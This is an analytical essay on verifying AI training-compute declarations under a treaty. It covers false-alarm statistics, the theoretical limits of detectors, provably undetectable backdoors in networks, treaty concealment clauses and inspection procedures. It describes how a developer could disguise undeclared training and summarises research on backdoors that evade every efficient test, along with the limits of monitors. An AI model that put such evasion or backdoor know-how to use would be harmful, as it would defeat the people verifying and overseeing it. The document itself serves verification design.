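Few developers pretrain models on 15 trillion tokens, and fewer publish enough records for a verifier to trust the model as a control. Repeating C's declared run 299 times would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 75 times as much as the real run. A verifier could feasibly train smaller controls, but a truthfully declared 10-billion-parameter model might score differently from 100-million-parameter controls because of its size. The controls' declarations also have to be true. If one of 19 controls is a disguised model that scores higher than C's, the lowest p-value C's model can get rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

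Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, raise a similar objection to tests of whether a model trained on a particular text. The false alarm rate depends on how models trained without that text would behave, but retraining a large commercial model is too expensive, so researchers often test the same model on other texts it hasn't seen. This fails in the paper's invented example, where half of the models not trained on the text still predict it well, while every model predicts the other texts badly. The actual false alarm rate is 50%, but the other texts suggest that it is zero. A verifier would make the same mistake by testing one honest model on thousands of prompts and counting the results as thousands of controls.

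They also describe a test that needs no controls. A publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before anyone collects it for training. Later, the publisher checks whether a model assigns the real number a higher probability than the alternatives. If the model wasn't trained on the real number, that number has at most a 1/1,000 chance of ranking first among 1,000 candidates.

A verifier could plant such numbers in text outside C's declared data. A clear preference for the real ones would suggest that C had trained on undeclared text, unless the declared data also contained copies. But the verifier would have to plant the numbers before C's training run, and a number that appears once in 60 trillion tokens may have no measurable effect on C.

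### How many flags are correct

Suppose developers declare 1,000 models, 50 of them disguised, and a test catches 90% of the disguised ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, it flags 45 disguised models and about 47.5 of the 950 honest ones, so only 49% of its flags are correct.

| Disguised models in 1,000 | False alarm rate | Disguised models flagged | Honest models flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
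| 50 | 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The proportions are the same with fewer models. If developers declare 20 models and one is disguised, a 5% false alarm rate means about one false accusation for each correct one.

The combined audit for removed refusals detected 93% of altered models and falsely flagged 14% of unaltered ones. If 5% of models were altered, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends judging a test by how much it detects at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or less, rather than by its average accuracy. Showing with 95% confidence that a test's false alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent controls with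 no false alarms.

Nobody knows what share of declared models would be disguised, and the share could depend on the test itself. If a good test deters most cheating, a larger proportion of its flags will be false alarms.

### Combining tests

Requiring two tests to agree reduces false alarms less when the tests tend to err on the same models. If each test flags 5% of honest models and their errors are independent, both flag the same honest model only 0.25% of the time. But if the errors follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example of two signatures, both flag it about 2.5% of the time.

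Accusing a developer whenever any one test gives an odd reading raises the false-alarm rate. Ten independent tests at 5% each would flag about 40% of honest models (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5% however strongly the tests correlate. With ten tests, the threshold for each becomes 0.005, and reaching a p-value that low requires at least 199 controls.

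The verifier needs fewer controls if it combines the scores first and calibrates once. For example, it could add up all ten scores for each control and for the declared model, then rank the totals. Any correlation between the tests affects the controls and an honest declared model in the same way, so 19 controls are again enough for a p-value of 0.05. However, the verifier has to fix the rule for combining scores before seeing the declared model's scores. If it uses honest models to learn how much weight to give each test, it needs separate controls for the ranking.

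Informal choices count as tests too. A verifier who looks through 32 layers and reports only the oddest one has run 32 tests. To rule out such choices, the verifier could write down its whole procedure and send the developer a hash of it before the model arrives.

Testing many models against the same controls also makes the models' p-values depend on one another. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates, the controls determine which p-value each score receives, so if they happen to score low, every declared model gets a lower p-value. With 19 controls, the correlation between two models' p-values is only 1/21, but its effect accumulates over many models. Suppose the verifier uses Fisher's method to combine the p-values of all declared models and test whether any is disguised. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three declared models per control, and large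 numbers of both, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gives 20.5%.

They also prove that a common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, still keeps the expected share of wrong flags at or below a chosen limit, q, when models share controls. The verifier sorts the p-values of all m models from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k models. With 20 models and q = 10%, flagging only one model requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, which again takes at least 199 controls. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share of wrong flags, which can be well above its average in an unlucky year.

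### Innocent causes of an odd reading

Honest developers use many techniques that could make a model seem to have trained for longer or shorter than declared. Most entries in the last column are expectations rather than measurements.

| Technique | What the developer does | Possible effect on a test of training length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Trains on a larger model's outputs | Lower loss than the declared tokens would explain |
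| Model merging | Averages the weights of several models | Low loss together with low quantization damage |
| Pruning | Removes weights or whole units | Altered spectrum, perhaps with traces of a larger parent's training |
| Quantization-aware training | Simulates rounding during training | Low quantization damage, which suggests short training |
| Changed data mixture | Adds more code or mathematics, for example | Unusually low loss on some kinds of text and high loss on others |
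| Long reinforcement learning | Runs far more updates than usual | Larger weight difference than in most honest models |

The evidence for merging comes from SmolLM3's averaged release. Nobody appears to have measured how quantization-aware training, a changed data mixture or long reinforcement learning affects estimates of training length.

*Training Leaves Traces* compares how several techniques affect its lineage score in small language models. The average score was 0.999 after rounding the weights to 8 or 6 bits, 0.998 after merging in an adapter and 0.937 after pruning. One model with 70% of its weights pruned scored 0.855. Models distilled from scratch scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. A lower score than expected against a committed checkpoint could therefore come from pruning rather than undeclared training.

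Comparing each model only with controls made using the same techniques, such as pruned models with pruned controls, would take 1,216 control models, because developers can combine the six techniques in 2⁶ = 64 ways and each combination needs 19 controls. For merging and pruning, the verifier could instead ask for the original checkpoints and repeat the step, which takes little computation. Checking a claim of distillation or long reinforcement learning takes more work, because the verifier has to replay training.

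### Limits on any detector

Even with unlimited controls, a test can't find a difference that isn't there. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. One such event is that the test flags the model, so

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

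If the distance between disguised and honest models is 0.3, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects at most 35% of disguised models. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test detects at most 31%. Detecting 90% of disguised models at a 1% false alarm rate requires a distance of at least 0.89. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the same bound to monitoring AI agents and adds that the bound covers everything a monitor receives, including reference records.

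*Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) states that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the lowest possible sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate is exactly 1 minus the distance. But the best test may reach this minimum only at a false alarm rate too high for any agreement. Suppose a signature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in honest and disguised models. A distance of 0.3 then puts the averages 0.77 standard deviations apart. The best test reaches the minimum sum of 0.70 by missing 35% of disguised models and flagging 35% of honest ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detects only 19% of disguised models, well below the upper limit of 35% for detection at that rate.

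Nobody has measured this distance for models with disguised training. A classifier that correctly sorts 80% of an equal mix of honest and disguised models would show that the distance is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If a classifier fails, that doesn't show the distance is small, because a better one might succeed.

Differences between honest developers lower the limit further. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) analyses software that flags student work as AI-written. If the false alarm rate is capped for every honest student, the student whose writing is closest to AI text determines how much the software can detect. The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose honest distilled models are within a distance of 0.05 of C's disguised ones. If the verifier keeps the false alarm rate for these honest models at 1%, it can detect at most 6% of the disguised ones. If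 it detects 80%, and a tenth of honest models are these distilled ones, it will wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of all honest models.

The verifier can increase the distance by collecting more evidence, such as committed checkpoints or replayed training segments. More samples also help, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) notes that N independent samples increase the distance at most N-fold, so ten samples can raise a distance of 0.01 to at most 0.1. Models that C disguised separately might count as independent samples, but repeated readings of one model would not.

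### Changes that no efficient test can find

A difference can also be impossible to detect in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for certain backdoors that let their owner change a model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Their proofs cover every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

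Their first construction adds a digital signature check to the model. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no one who can only query the model will be able to find an input where its answer differs from the original's. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the check.

A stronger result holds even if the verifier has all the weights and training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer draws those weights from a rigged distribution but otherwise follows the honest procedure exactly. The weights look like ordinary random numbers unless one knows a secret direction, along which they follow a regular pattern. Adding this direction to an input flips the model's answer. Finding the pattern would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar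 construction for another type of network relies on a different hardness assumption.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended this to some deep networks. In their construction, honest and backdoored weights are close in total variation distance, so even unlimited computation wouldn't help tell them apart. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers may not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be integers within a fixed range. The researchers also point out that the 2022 proof doesn't show that a backdoor gives its owner any special power. In one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key can find even stronger adversarial inputs.

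None of these theorems shows that C can hide 45 trillion tokens of training. They compare an honest training run with the same run using rigged random numbers, whereas C has to make a long run look like a short one. Developers also normally train all of a language model's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoors hidden from someone who has the weights could survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a later extension to some language models, but it is far from practical and assumes that even honest models contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

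Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. The result covers reconstructing a backdoor from known triggers, so it does not help a defender discover that one exists.

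The theorems mean that a verifier can't promise that a model contains no hidden change, even if it passes every efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest closing the gap in their stronger construction by having the verifier supply the random numbers or having several parties generate them together. Choi and colleagues propose a rule for training transcripts that derives the starting weights from a hash of the data, which would also take away most of the trainer's freedom to rig them.

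## What an agreement can do with evidence of disguise

An agreement could use a suspicious test result to justify a closer look at the developer, to prove that the developer hid or failed to declare a change, or to prove that it broke the compute limit. These uses need very different evidence.

| Use of the evidence | What the verifier has to show | What could be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer inspection | The model is unusual compared with honest ones | One weight test, fixed in advance, with a false alarm rate of about 5% |
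| Breach of a duty to declare changes | The weights changed and the declaration left the change out | A committed checkpoint and a failed retraining |
| Breach of a ban on deliberate concealment | The same, plus the purpose of the change | The same, plus messages, logs or interviews |
| Breach of the compute limit | Total training exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP | Chip records, or a recovered transcript of the real run that retraining confirms |

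A low standard of evidence is enough for closer inspection because a mistake does little harm. In the earlier example with a 5% false alarm rate, about half of all flags were wrong. Honest developers could accept that if they could clear themselves quickly and nobody treated a flag as an accusation. But a flag shouldn't by itself trigger a site visit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections on "credible information", a term missing from its list of definitions, and permits at most 20 a year in any one country. If every flag led to a challenge inspection, a country whose developers declared 400 honest models a year would reach that limit through false alarms alone.

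To prove a breach of the compute limit, the verifier has to show how much training took place. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the cap allows 10²⁴ / (6 × 10¹⁰) = 16.7 trillion tokens, only slightly more than C's declared 15 trillion. Take the invented signature from earlier, which estimates the token count with a standard error of 0.15 on a log₁₀ scale. A reading three standard errors above the cap would be

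16.7 × 10^0.45 ≈ 47 trillion tokens.

Without a disguise, C's model would give a reading of about 60 trillion, which is above that mark. A disguise that brought the reading down to 30 trillion would leave it only 1.7 standard errors above the cap. Nobody has demonstrated a real signature with even this precision, so weight tests can support a charge of excess training but aren't enough to establish it on their own.

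### What a ban on concealment covers

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that made concealment itself a violation. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, restricted defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of missile launchers. Both prohibited "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", which are a country's own satellites and other remote sensors, but exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

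The two sides didn't fully settle what the clause covered. Six days before the signing, the US delegation stressed that it applied to fitting out and berthing submarines. The Interim Agreement limited missile submarines, including those under construction, and a roof over a dock could hide them from satellites. The published record lists the US statement as unilateral, separate from the common understandings, and gives no Soviet reply.

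Later, the Soviet Union used the same clause against the United States, which had placed large shelters over its Minuteman missile silos during construction work. American officials said the shelters kept out the weather. After discussions, the United States made the shelters smaller, and the Soviet Union never had to prove their purpose.

C could similarly argue that instruction tuning is a current practice and that any effect on the signatures was incidental. C might not need this defence. The draft treaty repeats the 1972 ban almost word for word and drops the exemption, but it still protects only national technical means, which it defines as satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing. Examining a file the developer submitted is arguably none of these. An AI agreement would have to extend the ban to every verification method it uses.

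Even then, the word "deliberate" would require the verifier to prove purpose. A duty to declare every change to the weights avoids this problem, because the verifier only has to show that an undeclared change took place. For large runs, the draft similarly presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization aims to build superintelligence, whatever their actual intent.

### How nuclear inspectors handle an inconsistency

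Both 1972 agreements referred doubts about compliance to a Standing Consultative Commission of American and Soviet officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, the commission met twice a year and could discuss ambiguous situations as well as clear violations. But each side supplied information voluntarily, so the commission couldn't compel an answer.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has stronger powers and uses them in stages. Under its Model Additional Protocol of 1997, it must let a state explain an inconsistency before drawing any conclusion, and normally before asking for access to a site. It can also measure again. Baker and colleagues note that the agency often responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's physical inventory, which is slow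 and costly. If doubts remain, the agency can request a special inspection. Its Board of Governors, rather than the inspectors, decides whether the state has failed to comply.

North Korea's case went through these stages in 1992 and 1993. The country had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked for an explanation and then for a special inspection, which Scher and colleagues describe as a response to intelligence from other states. North Korea refused the inspection. The Board found it in non-compliance and reported that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Laboratory evidence had started the process, but the Board didn't have to establish how much plutonium North Korea had made.

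An AI agreement could allow the verifier to find that it cannot confirm a developer's declaration of how a model was trained. This finding would need much less proof than a finding of disguise, but it could still have consequences, such as a ban on using the model until the developer resolves the doubt.

### Rules for AI weights

Three rules would give a verifier most of what it needs:

- Developers declare every change they make to the weights after pretraining, however small.
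- They keep checkpoints and commit to the hashes during training.
- When a test flags a model, they supply the relevant part of the transcript or let the verifier retrain segments of the run.

The draft treaty covers only part of this, because C's disguising fine-tune is too small to require a report. The treaty also defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which arguably excludes averaging two checkpoints and pruning or reordering hidden units. The reporting duty should therefore apply to any change in the weights. To spare hobbyists, an agreement could limit the duty to developers who submit models with more than 10²² FLOP of total training.

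For monitored runs, the draft lets its technical body request checkpoints, including the final model, but its article on training doesn't require developers to keep every checkpoint or commit to hashes. Keeping files for years would allow better detectors to be used on them if they appear, but Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data for perhaps only days, especially if checks find no discrepancy. Developers could keep weights and hashes for much longer than the most sensitive training data, but once that data is gone, nobody can retrain the segments that used it.

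The response to a flag could work like this:

1. The verifier tells the developer which result was unusual.
2. Within five days, the developer explains the result and supplies the matching part of the transcript.
3. The verifier repeats the step that supposedly explains the result. It also retrains the declared post-training and a few random pretraining segments.
4. If the results don't match, investigators examine chip records, interview staff and inspect sites.
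5. The agreement's governing council clears the developer, accepts a corrected declaration, declares the model unconfirmed or finds a violation.

The five-day limit comes from the draft treaty, which also gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. Refusing to answer could itself count as a violation, an option Baker and colleagues also raise. A successful disguise produces no flag, so the verifier should also put some randomly chosen models through the third step.

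### An honest developer with an odd model

Suppose Developer A, whose declaration is true, releases a weighted average of two checkpoints, as the developers of SmolLM3 did. The model combines low loss with low quantization damage, so the two signatures contradict each other. It scores above all 19 control models, none of which is an average of checkpoints, so the verifier flags it.

A points to the averaging in its declaration. The verifier checks the hashes of both checkpoints, calculates 0.9W₁ + 0.1W₂ and compares the result with the declared weights. The two sets of weights match apart from rounding, and the calculation takes minutes.

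The match doesn't show how A made the two checkpoints, so the verifier also retrains parts of the run. Repeating the 50 billion tokens of instruction tuning takes about two days on 16 H100s. Repeating three pretraining segments of 10 billion tokens each takes a little over one more day, provided A saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens. The retrained results all match A's checkpoints within the tolerance, and the council clears A within two weeks of the flag.

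The verifier can now add A's model to the controls, which makes the next averaged model look less odd. It should also add the randomly audited models, because adding only false alarms would skew the controls toward high scores and make a disguised model harder to notice.

If Developer A had forgotten to declare the averaging, the procedure could end with a corrected declaration and a warning. The same would apply to Developer B, which left out its instruction tuning. Once B supplied the data and settings, retraining would show that B was not hiding anything larger.

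### Developer C in the same procedure

Suppose C committed to checkpoints from the first 15 trillion tokens of its real run and declared 50 billion tokens of instruction tuning after that. The verifier flags the model, and C blames an unusual data mixture.

The verifier reruns the instruction tuning from the last committed checkpoint and, as in the earlier example, gets weights far from the declared ones. This shows that C's record is false, whatever the reason.

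C could now claim that it forgot to declare an extra stage of pretraining, but the cap allows only about 1.7 trillion tokens beyond the declared 15 trillion. Admitting to more than that would mean admitting that it broke the limit. To claim a shorter stage, C would have to produce a record of how that stage led to the declared weights, and it has no committed checkpoints to support one. C could also stop cooperating, in which case the council could act on the refusal and the unconfirmed declaration.

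By this stage, the verifier can prove a breach of the duty to declare changes. To prove a breach of the compute limit, it needs evidence from outside the weights. Training on the missing 45 trillion tokens took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s, so investigators can look for a gap of that size in the chip records. They can also talk to staff. Baker and colleagues list the employees likely to know about each kind of violation, including the engineers who deceive the verification system as well as those who carry out the training. If C assigned different people to the disguise than to the training, it created more potential witnesses.

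The United States or China could still block the case to protect one of its own developers. Under the draft treaty, they are the first members of the Executive Council, whose decisions, including those on challenge inspections, need consensus.

Another article of the draft allows sabotage and even military action, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft presumes that any unauthorized training run above the limit has this aim, so a government could cite a weight test that suggests excess training as grounds for an attack. An agreement should state that weight tests alone never count as "credible evidence".

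### Secrets, evaders and disputed statistics

Developers have legitimate reasons to alter weights. Unlearning can remove dangerous knowledge, and a company may rearrange a model's weights to make its methods harder for rivals to reconstruct. The proposed rules allow both if the developer declares the change and keeps the earlier version available for checking. A version saved before unlearning still contains the dangerous knowledge, so it should stay on the developer's premises, and the verifier should test it only through the confidential access described earlier.

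State secrets are harder to accommodate. The draft treaty allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, and a government could use that exception to hide a run like C's.

Publishing the tests would help evaders, but it would also let outsiders find errors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published their classifier, which recognises AI training from readings such as a chip's power use and temperature. Over five rounds, they invented ways to fool it and retrained it on the results.

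The researchers then tested the classifier on each of 20 families of evasion strategies after training it on the other 19. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, including on attacks designed with the help of earlier versions of the classifier, but fell below 90% for five families. The researchers have invited others to try to defeat it.

That result is encouraging for openness, but it may not apply to weights. Training takes more computation than running a model, and the extra energy use is hard to hide. Nobody has found a comparable physical limit on what a fine-tune can do to a signature. Retraining depends much less on secrecy, because the verifier can publish the whole procedure and keep secret only which segments it will retrain.

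A government may also dispute the statistics. If the verifier reports a p-value of 0.05, the accused government can reply that its model is one of the 1 in 20 honest models that score this high. Running the same test again wouldn't settle the dispute. A failed retraining is much harder to dismiss, because the accused government's own experts can load the same checkpoint, train on the same data and compare the results.

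Governments have also disagreed about less technical evidence. In the late 1970s, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reported that the Soviet Union had exploited loopholes in the 1972 SALT I agreements but had committed no clear-cut violation. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had recently accused the Soviet Union of cheating. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, Vance relied largely on the secret proceedings of the Standing Consultative Commission and a White House panel. An AI agreement would probably face similar disputes, which is another reason to base accusations on checks that both sides can repeat.

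Baker and colleagues mention partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many small, unclear ones. Weight tests would be a poor basis for such penalties, because about half of the penalties could fall on honest developers.

### Weight tests in current proposals

The main verification proposals of 2025 and 2026 concentrate on chips and people. The draft treaty relies on chip registers, continuous monitoring of data centres, reruns of declared work, whistleblowers and inspections. Its technical body can obtain the final model, but the articles on training and chip use don't provide for using the model's weights to infer how it was trained. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification don't include tests of a model's weights either, though such tests could fit among the less robust supplements the paper suggests, such as satellite images.

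MIRI's more recent *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) has the same focus. It deals with a developer who trains a model across thousands of small, unregistered groups of chips. The draft treaty already prohibited this, but each group could stay below the limit for registration. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per group, which it estimates nearly doubles the cost of such a network and requires five times as many groups. It relies on chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to find the network.

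If those measures failed, weight tests would help only if the developer submitted the model, which a developer using it in secret would not do. A developer who wanted to sell the model openly might declare it as the product of a smaller training run, and its weights could then be the verifier's only evidence of the real run.

As of early October 2026, no international agreement capping training compute appears to be in force, and no public negotiation appears to cover examining weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty doesn't yet exist.

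Even without a treaty, developers could still adopt one of the rules by publishing a hash of each checkpoint during training, which takes almost no effort and doesn't reveal the weights. If an agreement came into force years later, its verifier would have dated references for the models whose developers had done this and kept the checkpoints. For other models, the verifier would have to rely on whatever checkpoints the developers chose to supply.
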